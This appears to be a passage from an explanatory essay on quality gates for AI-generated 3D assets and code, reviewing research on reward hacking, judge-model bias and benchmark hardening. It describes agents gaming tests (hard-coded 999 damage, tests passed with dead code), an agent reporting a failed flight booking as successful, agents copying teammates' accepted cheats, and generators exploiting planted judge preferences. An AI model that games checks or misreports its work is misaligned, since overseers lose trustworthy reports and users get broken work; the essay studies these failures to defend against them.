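Mutation testing takes much more computing, since the suite has to run again for every fault. Its score is also still a proxy, and an agent that sees which planted faults survived can write a narrow test for each one without thinking about what the program is for. Asking an agent to use the technique may not help much either. Luu reports in *agentic testing* that agents told to use a particular testing method often wrote their usual tests inside a new framework, or used the method too superficially to benefit from it.

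### Code that somebody has to extend

A studio may want to reuse a lantern's modelling script for a lit version, a broken one and a wall-mounted one. A test of the finished lantern won't show whether the script is still easy to change. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, an opinion piece by a software executive, summarises a study in which code got worse as agents kept extending it. The article's figures come from an earlier version of the study with 20 problems. The current version, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 agents on 36 problems with a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent received new requirements and had to build on its own earlier code.

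They measured two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. Each function has a mass of

complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity counts the independent paths through the function, and erosion is the fraction of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the lantern script has a main function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with complexity 4 and 16 lines each. The main function has a mass of 200 and the others 160 in total, so erosion is 56%. If the agent adds the broken lantern by putting more branches into the main function, taking it to complexity 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 69%.

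Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human Python projects from public repositories. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, but in smaller steps. The rates of increase are harder to compare than the levels, because each stage of the benchmark adds a feature, while a recorded change in a human project can be any size.

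Instructions to avoid wasteful code made the models' initial code cleaner but did less to improve the trend over later stages. Only GPT-5.4 finished with cleaner code than it started with. With the instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

TechRadar presents the study as a warning that passing tests can hide a deteriorating program. That is plausible, but most of the code in the study did not pass all its tests, as the best result of any agent was 14.8%. The agents also never saw the tests or their results, so visible checks can't explain the erosion. Agents seem to add code wherever that is easiest, even without a gate to satisfy. If a studio added erosion to its gate, it would have another proxy to guard against gaming, since splitting a function of complexity 20 into two of complexity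 10 cuts its contribution to the erosion score to zero whether or not the split makes sense.

### Reports from users

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving in everyday use, taken from public posts. A language model labelled 217 as reward hacking, 87 as faked measurements and 45 as tampering with tests. A report can have several labels, so these cover at most 349 reports, just under 10% of the total. Nobody has verified the incidents. People also seldom post about jobs that went well, and they can't post about false passes they never noticed. The collection can suggest faults to test for, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur, because the total number of jobs is unknown.

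Far fewer cases meet stricter criteria. METR, which evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Published test scores also need caution. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers got perfect or near-perfect scores on most of eight well-known agent benchmarks without solving a single task.

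## Using a model as the judge

A model that takes images as input can often tell a lantern from a box, which is impossible from a triangle count alone. The studio could write a rubric in ordinary words, with items such as "the handle meets the body on both sides" and "the glass is separate from the frame", then give a judge model some views of each lantern and ask for a mark out of 10. That would cover much of what Poly Haven leaves to a person's judgement.

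The studio still has to decide which marks are good enough. If it accepts 7 and above, it has another floor, and a generator under pressure will drift towards whatever gets a 7 with the least work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise,

where the bias is whatever the judge rewards besides quality, such as length or a confident tone. Triangle counts are biased too, but the studio can work out on paper how to inflate one. With a judge model, it has to find out by experiment.

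### Agreement with people

Judge models are cheap enough to run on every object. In *Hi3DEval*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues had several AI models score thousands of generated 3D objects, which took 20 to 60 seconds and cost an average of $0.15 per object. At that price, judging 400 lanterns would cost the studio $60. If the studio has only one artist, most of the lanterns may otherwise go unchecked.

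Zhang and colleagues then trained a scorer on these marks, with a video of the object turning as its input. They tested it on 1,000 pairs of objects that people had already compared, and measured how often its scores matched people's preferences (guessing would match 50% of the time).

| Aspect | Scorer, objects made from text | Scorer, objects made from an image | GPT-4o, objects made from text |
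|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible shape | 77.4% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Fine detail in the shape | 72.5% | 70.3% | 68.9% |
| Texture quality | 75.5% | 75.3% | 67.7% |
| Fit between texture and shape | 74.9% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| Match with the request | 72.6% | 71.0% | 64.9% |

CLIP Score, an older measure of how well a picture matches a text, agreed with people's choices on only 56% to 61% of the pairs of objects made from text, so the newer scorer is a real improvement. Its choices still differ from people's on roughly a quarter of the pairs. It does worst on fine detail and on the match with the request, and GPT-4o, comparing rendered views, was also weakest on the match. This weakness is a problem because a studio that asked for a storm lantern mainly needs the judge to detect when it gets something else.

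The ranking of the aspects is rough, though. Zhang and colleagues report no error bars, and if half the pairs were of each kind, each figure could be off by about four points. People also disagree about close pairs, so no scorer could reach 100%.

A judge's agreement with people on pairs also doesn't show where to set a minimum score. In one example, people gave the shape of a teapot 7.5 and GPT-4.1 gave it 5.0. A judge that scored every object 2.5 points too low would rank all the pairs correctly but still reject this teapot if the minimum were 6.

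Model judges do better on narrow questions about text. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether answers to medical and science questions met individual rubric criteria, then compared their verdicts with the majority view of three stronger models.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
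|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

The panel can be wrong, and one of its members, GPT-5.4, is closely related to GPT-5. But the panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other in comparable studies. So on a question this narrow, a strong judge model is probably about as good as a second expert, which is a good reason to use one.

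The last two columns are shares of all verdicts, so they make the risk look smaller than it is. If half the criteria are really unmet, GPT-4o-mini's 10.3% in medicine means it credits about 21% of the unmet ones.

### What the judge sees

How much a judge can catch depends on the material it gets.

| The judge sees | Faults it could notice | Faults that stay invisible |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's report | skipped steps, errors in the log | anything the report omits or gets wrong |
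| The file or the modelling script | missing materials, default names, copied answers | most of what the lantern looks like |
| Rendered views | a wrong shape, garish glass, a floating handle | real size, hidden geometry, usually the layout of the faces |
| The lantern in the game | wrong size, slow drawing, a handle that won't bend | whatever nobody tries |

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a /goal command that relies on the first kind of evidence. The user writes a condition, and after each turn a small, fast model reads the conversation so far and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible to meet. According to Anthropic's documentation, this evaluator runs no commands and reads no files. It can read test output in the conversation if the agent has run the tests, but if the agent has written "the glass now looks realistic" without rendering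 the lantern, the evaluator has only that sentence to judge by. The documentation therefore advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, and to name the command that proves them.

MPT Solutions' *Goodhart's Law Just Got a Slash Command* retells a case from a guide to the slash command. An agent built a space shooter consisting of a triangle, a dot and three pixels of stars, and it passed every machine check. The guide's remedy was a longer specification, with visual checks for each of three new games. For one of these games, the test setup left out all text, so the screenshots had no on-screen display. The game still passed its visual check, which did not include a test for one. The display did appear in a browser, but the check would also have passed a game that had none.

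MPT Solutions calls the transcript the artefact's "lawyer, not its auditor", which seems a little harsh, since test output in a transcript is better evidence than the agent's own summary. It advises using the command only where the goal and the measure are the same, and counts passing tests as such a case. That seems too generous, because some of the agents that Ma and colleagues studied passed every test with dead or missing library code.

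A judge that reads the file doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of it. But a mesh file is mostly a long list of coordinates, and few readers could tell from them whether an object's handle touches its body. The part names are much easier to read, and the agent chooses them, so a judge that relies on them is still relying on the agent's description.

Rendered views are the obvious choice for judging 3D work, but they don't show scale, because the camera usually moves back until the object fits the picture. A 30 cm lantern and a 30 m one look identical. Including Poly Haven's human-sized figure would solve this. An extra view with the edges of the faces drawn in would show their layout. Zhang and colleagues also rendered their objects without colour, which helps distinguish a real groove from a painted one.

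### A booking in words only

A judge can also have the evidence in front of it and believe the summary instead. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, describe an AI agent that handled a request from a simulated airline customer. Take the rubric item "the agent fulfilled the customer's request". Three events in the record bear on it:

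1. The agent called the booking tool.
2. The tool returned an error, "payment amount does not add up".
3. The agent reported that it had successfully booked the flight.

A judge with a generic rubric passed this run with a score of at least 0.85 out of 1. The third event satisfies the wording of the rubric item, although the second shows that the booking failed. A better item would be "the last call to the booking tool returned a confirmation", because the confirmation comes from the airline's system, not the agent. Similarly, if an agent reports that a lantern has "clean loops around the handle", the item should require a render of the bent handle.

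Quinn and colleagues measured how often this kind of mistake occurs. Their *false-pass rate* is

failed runs that the judge passed / all failed runs.

The airline run comes from τ-bench, a simulation of airline and retail customer service that decides success by comparing the final database with the correct one. The judge had no access to this comparison. Quinn and colleagues used 173 runs, 85 to develop a rubric, 26 to choose between versions and 62 for the final test. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did the customer-service work and judged it.

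The researchers derived the new rubric from examples. The judge model first marked some development runs with a generic rubric. It then received the runs it had misjudged, with their true outcomes, and rewrote the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure. The researchers repeated this process and kept the version that agreed best with the outcomes of the 26 selection runs. The final rubric had five criteria, including tool calls without errors and a request fulfilled with the customer's explicit confirmation.

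| Result on the 62 test runs | Generic rubric | Induced rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs passed, out of 52 | 9 (17.3%) | 6 (11.5%) |
| Successful runs passed, out of 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of passed runs that had failed | 82% | 75% |
| Agreement with the true outcome | 72.6% | 77.4% |

The induced rubric passed six failures, a third fewer than the other rubric's nine, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as passing failures "roughly half as often". The difference comes from three airline runs, and if the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same rubric a quarter of the time. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rates were nearly equal, at 23 and 22 of 47 failed runs.

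Under either rubric, most of the runs that the judge passed had actually failed. Quinn and colleagues argue that a false rejection matters little because it "merely costs a retry", but each retry gives a bad run another chance to pass. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the true outcome 83.9% of the time, more often than this judge did under either rubric, so agreement alone is a poor measure of a judge when most of the work is bad.

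These rates come from a small model on hard tasks, and the stronger judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison would presumably do better. Two details apply more easily to other judges. The run fails if the judge's reply is missing or unreadable, so a crashed check does not count as a pass. A judge's stated reasons also need checking. Using the induced rubric, the judge rejected the airline booking, but the main criterion it cited was whether the customer had proved their identity, which had little to do with the payment error.

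### Turning taste into criteria

In 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a design in which one agent makes the artefact and another evaluates it. Agents that assessed their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator still tended to be generous, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the generator self-critical.

The first task was designing web pages. "Is this design beautiful?" is hard to answer consistently, so the engineer wrote four criteria:

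- *Design quality* asks whether colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- *Originality* asks for signs of deliberate choices, and fails stock components and clichés of AI design such as purple gradients over white cards.
- *Craft* covers spacing, contrast and other technical basics.
- *Functionality* asks whether users can find what they need and complete tasks without guessing.

The first two criteria counted for more because the generator already did well on the others. The engineer also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores, to bring its judgments closer to the engineer's own. In each of 5 to 15 rounds, the evaluator used the live page in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique, and the generator then revised the page.

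Scores generally rose before levelling off. For a Dutch art museum, the generator had produced a polished but predictable page by the ninth round, then replaced it in the tenth with a 3D gallery that visitors walk through. However, the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The generator could also read the criteria, and their wording shaped the results. For example, the phrase "museum quality" pushed the designs towards one look. Pages improved even in the first round, before any feedback, so part of the gain came from telling the generator what good work was, as with the instruction to keep the office chair's outline.

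For whole applications, the engineer added a planning agent and gave each criterion a hard threshold, so a stage of work failed if any score was too low. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on tests for whether the work was finished. One stage of building a program for making retro video games had 27 of these tests. A single agent given the same request produced a game maker whose characters didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced one in which the engineer could play a game, though a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

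The evaluator needed several rounds of correction first. Early on, it found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Even after the corrections, it missed small layout faults, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features. On a later project, a music program, it found that the record button captured no sound and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. But it couldn't hear, so it was little help in judging the quality of the music.

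This is one engineer's account of the company's own models, with few examples. The full system cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent and also had a planner, so the playable game doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The engineer also found that the evaluator was less useful with a newer model on tasks the model could already do reliably.

### What a generator learns about its judge

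To find out how training exploits a judge's preferences, Wang and colleagues planted some. They took a judge's ordinary score and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or praise for itself. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the total. Because they knew the score without the bonus, they could see when the two parted. The results for training on instruction-following were:

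| Planted preference | Step at which exploitation began | Score on a separate instruction test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| A fixed format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |

The untrained model scored 31.7, so training on any of the three biased judges made it worse. In a parallel experiment on health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the plain judge and 36.1 after training on the one biased towards self-praise.

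The model may have exploited the preference for certain words first because, early in training, answers containing them were slightly more likely than others to be good, so training reinforced the words along with the quality. Self-praise was more common in worse answers, which may be why the model took longer to learn to use it. In two of the eight experiments, the model never exploited the preference, probably because it seldom produced the favoured feature. A bias towards a feature that is common in good work is therefore likely to cause trouble soonest, and it is also the hardest to notice because the early results look fine.

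A second judge may not expose the problem. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares answers, the self-praising model from the instruction experiment scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted preference scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge also favoured the model's habits, although the self-praising model from the health experiment lost points on the same test. Because the planted bonus was large and deliberate, these results show how a bias affects training but don't measure how biased ordinary judges are.

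Judges may also favour their own model's writing, which Quinn and colleagues list among the known causes of false passes. Their experiment can't isolate this effect, since the same model did the work and judged it. Mahmoud and colleagues chose their panel of judges from three companies to depend less on any one judge's preferences. Quinn and colleagues found no sign that longer runs fooled the judge. Under the generic rubric, it passed 5 of the 18 shortest failed runs and none of the 17 longest.

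Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on an unaltered judge, GPT-4o-mini, and examined the criteria that the judge newly credited the model with meeting at each stage. The share of these credits that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, wrong credits made up only 10% to 20% of this judge's verdicts. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it counts all verdicts and not just new credits, but the rise during training shows why an agreement rate from ordinary answers can't be relied on once a generator has adapted to the judge. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of new credits that the whole panel rejected stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb.

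Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the cases, the judge gave credit for an answer that met only part of a criterion. The criterion might ask for "a brass frame and a glass globe", for example, and the answer mention only the frame. In 35%, the judge assumed something the answer didn't state. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something related to what the rubric asked for, such as a candle holder instead of a wick. Splitting compound criteria into single ones should help with the first kind of mistake.

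Another approach is to stop the generator from optimising for the same rubric throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, and works best when it removes 30% to 50% of the criteria. Scores given by a stronger judge on unfamiliar questions rose by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

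A stronger judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when applying the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training when judging without it. Most of the gains were on criteria for whether something is present, while accuracy, concision and relevance declined. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more claims, a kind of padding. A lantern rubric that lists twenty parts would encourage the same result, because a cluttered lantern with all twenty would get full marks unless some item penalised clutter.

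## Why repairing one loophole tends to open another

When a quality gate accepts a bad artefact, the obvious repair is to find out how it passed and add a rule against that. The rule usually blocks that route, but the next artefacts may be just as useless if the easiest remaining way to pass doesn't require useful ones.

### Three rules for one crate

Suppose a studio wants a model of an old wooden crate for a barn scene and requires at least 3,000 triangles to get some detail. The generator submits a plain box and reaches the minimum by splitting its flat sides into more triangles. The check doesn't measure whether the triangles shape anything, and it also rules out a good 400-triangle crate for the back of the barn.

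The studio adds a shape check that requires at least 100 *flat sides*, counting connected faces in the same plane as one, so splitting a face no longer helps. But a plain box has six flat sides, so a crate with sixteen small blocks stuck to it has 6 + 16 × 6 = 102, and the studio gets crates covered in meaningless knobs. The check doesn't measure whether a part has a purpose, and it now rejects a good plywood crate made of six panels, which has only 36 flat sides.

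The next rule allows at most ten parts shorter than 5 cm, so a careful crate with 24 modelled nail heads fails. The generator switches to three of Blender's standard cylinders, each as big as a bucket, stuck to the lid of its crate. Each cylinder has 34 flat sides, which brings the total to 108. The generator's crate can't be stacked and looks absurd, but no rule covers either fault.

The three cylinders would also have passed before the last rule was added. The generator had found the blocks first, and the repair moved it to another loophole that already existed. Each of the three rules described a feature of the previous bad crate rather than what makes something a crate. A rule requiring at least four separate boards on each side, with gaps between them, would still reject the plywood crate. But a generator that places 24 spaced boards has built most of a slatted crate, even if it is optimised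 only to pass.

### 132 passes for an unplayable game

*The 132-Task Lie*, a developer's note from May 2026, describes a real project with several loopholes at once. AI agents were building a game in which the player walks through a portal, fights enemies in another world and returns stronger. For about six weeks, an automated test reported a pass after each of 132 consecutive tasks, although this central part had never worked.

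Three shortcuts together produced the passes. The test applied 999 points of damage directly to show that enemies could die, so the player's attack never ran. The pass rule covered the code and whether it ran, but not movement, and the player stood on the same spot in every snapshot. The portal opened, but the world behind it didn't exist in the running game, and the transition failed without an error.

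The logs had recorded the player's position and the missing attacks, but the developer investigated only after a person said the game was "completely unplayable". The developer then found all three shortcuts within three tasks. The repaired gate requires the player to move at least one pixel. The game now creates the other world when it starts, and the automated player chases enemies and attacks them. The next run passed with three kills at an ordinary 15 points of damage.

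Repairing only one of the shortcuts would have left the game broken. The new minimum for movement also looks weak, since a player who twitches by a pixel meets it. Making the automated player fight is a better repair, because the test now uses the same code as a real player. The developer presents this as a single case and doesn't know whether the new gate will catch the next combination of faults.

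### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that, under certain conditions, whatever a score leaves out will suffer. They assume that:

- a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each;
- the system's score depends on only some of these attributes, and rises with each of them;
- all the attributes draw on shared resources, so at the limit, more of one means less of another;
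- each attribute has a minimum, and the system keeps improving its score as far as it can.

If the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without affecting the score and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the score includes. The score would rise, so the state wouldn't be final.

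Their example is a feed of recommended content with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the score counts only the first two attributes, and none can fall below zero. If the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, its value is 16. As the system shifts resources to raise the score, the feed can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where its value is 20, the highest possible. It ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where its value is 14.1. The score rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1, so nobody could tell from it when to stop.

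A minimum of zero limits the damage here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases without such a minimum. If pushing any attribute far enough always makes the state impossible or worse overall, and a missing attribute can fall low enough, the total value drops without bound.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion for an agent that still gives unmeasured qualities part of their true weight. The agent usually puts less than the ideal effort into those qualities, and never more, but its effort needn't drop to the minimum. A generator trained on human work seems to behave more like this agent.

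### Adding a measure

In the feed example, adding diversity to the score raises the final total from 14.1 to 17.3, but well-being still ends at zero. Adding measures can therefore improve the overall result while the remaining loss falls entirely on whatever the score still omits.

Floors can shift the loss more visibly. Suppose a crate has four qualities under the same limit on the sum of squares. The generator meets each floor exactly and divides the remainder evenly among the other qualities.

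| Floors | Detail | Shape | Editable layout | Drawing speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Detail 7 | 7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 19.4 |
| Detail 7, shape 5 | 7 | 5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 19.2 |
| Detail 7, shape 5, layout 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 18 |

The second and third minimums only restore qualities the crate had before any minimums were set, but together they reduce drawing speed from 4.1 to 1. Adding a fourth minimum of 5 for speed would make the gate impossible to pass. The first minimum causes the problem, and lowering it to 5 would let all four qualities return to 5. Before adding a rule, a studio should therefore check whether an older one is too strict.

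### Where an ordinary gate differs

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for an ordinary gate. An agent that stops once it meets the floors doesn't optimise indefinitely, and the qualities don't always compete for resources. For example, naming a crate's parts properly doesn't affect its shape, and a crate well below its triangle ceiling can gain a handle without losing anything.

The theorem is too optimistic in assuming that the person values whatever the score measures and so gets at least that from the system. Nobody values a triangle count for its own sake, so padding it may reduce drawing speed without benefiting the studio at all.

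Maier and colleagues distinguish between cases where optimising a proxy stays useful, becomes useless or does harm. They argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because the true goal can't be written as a formula. Their argument concerns strong, continued optimisation, such as training a generator on a gate's results. It is weaker for one agent making one crate, since a person can inspect the crate and reject it.

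The first theorem covers only a fixed gate, but a person can also change the gate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes to the score can guarantee improvement under three conditions. The score must cover the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the most value gained per unit of resources. The system must also waste no resources and change the world only a little between updates. If the system can waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the person does best to switch it off at once.

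For the crate, the sensitivity of a quality at level s is 1/(2s), so the lowest quality has the highest sensitivity. In the last row of the table, the studio should stop pushing detail and turn to drawing speed. This differs from repairing the latest loophole, because the studio has to consider every quality it cares about, including those that no check measures. The guarantee also depends on small steps, but a generator can replace the whole crate between versions of the gate.

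Another of their remedies is to hold the unmeasured attributes constant, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard to arrange in general, but a studio can get close by starting from a good crate and letting the agent change only the handle.

### When repairs come to an end

Repairs can end when a script can test for the whole property. For example, a studio that 3D-prints a crate needs the model to have a closed surface, with no holes. Its first check might reject any edge that belongs to only one face. An empty file passes, so the studio also requires at least one face. A mesh with three faces meeting at an edge passes too, so the studio requires exactly two faces at every edge. After that, there is little left to exploit, because meeting the rule is practically the same as having a closed surface. The same is true of checking that a file is valid when its format has a complete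 written definition. But the studio has finished only the check for a closed surface, and a crate that passes it can still be ugly.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the repairs. One model tries to pass a check without doing the task, and a second repairs the check. An honest solution then has to pass the repaired version. The process repeats until the first model finds no more loopholes or the budget runs out.

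Repairing the loopholes worked best on KernelBench, where every task asks for a program that produces the right output quickly, and all the tasks share one checking program. The repairs cut the success rate of a stronger model's attempts to cheat from 76% to 0%. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, which vary much more and have their own tests, the rate fell only from 39% to 17%. Individual tasks often had several unrelated loopholes, so closing one left the others open.

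In a follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved the checks out of the agent's reach and then repaired them repeatedly. They tested the result on 102 Terminal Bench tasks with Claude Opus 5 as the attacker. When the attacker couldn't read the checks, its success rate fell from 70% to 12% of attempts. When it could, the rate fell from 99% to 63%, and was still falling at each stage they measured. Both teams told the models to cheat, so these figures show how many loopholes remained, not how often an ordinary agent would use them.

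A gate can also work with loopholes left in it, provided that using them takes more effort than honest work. Let h be the cost of an honest crate, g the cost of carrying out the cheapest trick, s the cost of discovering the trick, and n the number of crates it works on. Honest work is cheaper if

g + s/n > h.

Suppose an agent takes 40 minutes to complete a crate honestly and 5 minutes with the trick, which takes 60 minutes to discover. For a single crate, honest work is faster, because the trick takes 65 minutes including discovery. Over two crates the trick averages 35 minutes per crate, and over twenty it averages 8 minutes.

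A repair that makes a trick harder to find raises only s, which matters less with each crate that reuses the trick. A repair that makes the trick slower to carry out raises g, and once g exceeds 40 minutes, honest work takes less time however many crates the studio orders. But if the generator can't make a crate honestly at all, h is effectively infinite and no repair of this kind will make it work honestly.

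### Shortcuts that other agents copy

An agent that can see another agent's trick doesn't have to discover it. Vaid (2026) studied this in a November preprint, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents in teams could open a file showing their teammates' earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests.

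Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work. Cheating may be more likely on some problems than others, which would exaggerate this difference. Vaid therefore ran experiments that gave agents the same cheat and changed only the record around it. Agents copied the cheat in 96% of cases when the record marked it as accepted, and in 68% when the record also included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

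Catching the cheat at the start wasn't enough either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always labelled as rejected. Vaid thinks the "accepted" label acts as permission, which would explain why changing it matters so much. Since agents also copied rejected cheats, they seem to learn the method from the record too. In terms of the inequality, the record brings s close to zero for everyone who reads it.

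The timing of a warning also mattered. After an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but copying depends heavily on the model. A single accepted cheat also raised cheating by GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test that no honest solution could pass. Agents might copy much less from each other when honest work can pass.

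A studio that repairs its gate should also deal with the crates that passed the old one, since an agent may copy them. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. No one has tested whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops the copying.

### The price of tightening

Each rule for the crate refused some good work, and such losses add up. If ten rules each refuse 5% of good crates independently, together they refuse

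1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or two good crates in five. For this reason the Blender project dropped three candidate checks that good models had failed.

To measure the trade-off, Zeng and colleagues first moved the checks out of reach, after which honest attempts passed 94% of the time. They then collected successful cheats and repaired each task's checks once, with and without testing whether legitimate work still passed. The last column gives Claude Opus 5's success rate when it could read the checks.

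| Repair | Honest attempts that pass | Cheating attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| One repair, untested | 83% | 73% |
| One repair, tested | 94% | 83% |
| Repeated repairs, tested | 91% | 63% |

Testing a single repair kept the honest solutions working but left more loopholes open than an untested repair did. Repeating the repair and the tests preserved more honest solutions and closed more loopholes than the untested repair. The tests included a review of each change, a rerun of known good solutions and a new attempt to solve the task. For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues had used only one reference solution per task, and one repair blocked a legitimate programming technique without being noticed because the reference solution didn't use it.

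SWE-bench Verified is a repaired version of an earlier software benchmark, SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these 500, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, so that correct solutions could fail.

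In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required specific details of how the programmer had written the solution. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so any solution without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

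The 59.4% rate applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them, not to the whole benchmark. Still, it amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI also has an interest in finding that the tests are at fault when its models fail, though its examples are easy to verify.

The overly strict tests had also created a loophole, because a test that requires an unstated detail rejects valid solutions that lack it but passes a model that has memorized the original answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes.

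OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. After an audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others were so lenient that incomplete work could pass. Leniency was the label that the reviewing engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks. Making every test stricter would have helped where tests were too lenient but made the overly strict ones worse, so each task needs its own repair.

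## Arranging reviews that the generator cannot prepare for

A studio that has repaired its gate three times can keep adding rules, or it can change what information the generator has before a review, who does the reviewing and which lanterns they look at. These changes make it harder to score well on a proxy without achieving the intended result, but they don't make the proxy a closer measure of that result.

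### Checks that run afterwards

Suppose gamed lanterns pass each of four held-back checks half the time. If the checks are independent, about 6% of the gamed lanterns (0.5⁴) pass all four. Adding checks also increases false rejections. If each check rejects 5% of good lanterns, the four together reject nearly one in five.

Independent checks are hard to arrange. Four checks that use the same front view will miss the same fault at the back. In the extreme case, all four together stop no more gamed lanterns than one alone.

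Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, tried held-back tests on three coding agents. The agents worked on 154 hard programming problems in folders that contained each problem's tests, except for 30%, up to ten per problem, that the researchers held back without telling the agents. On the 145 problems with fair tests, Claude Code wrote seven programs that passed the visible tests without properly solving the problem, and the held-back tests exposed four of them. The other three relied on a shortcut that worked because the problem's tests were poorly chosen. The held-back tests also failed two of Claude Code's honest solutions.

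A random sample of the visible tests misses the same faults as the rest. It is good at catching memorised answers, and no program with hard-coded answers passed every test on these 145 problems. To catch subtler faults, a held-back check should measure something the visible tests don't, as Zhao and colleagues did by testing features in combination.

In the same experiment, judge models that read the code were very good at spotting clear cases, and the held-back tests added little. But people mostly reviewed solutions that some method had already flagged, so a cheat that every method missed would not be counted. Gabor and colleagues suggest using held-back tests as a first filter, since they cost less to run than the judges.

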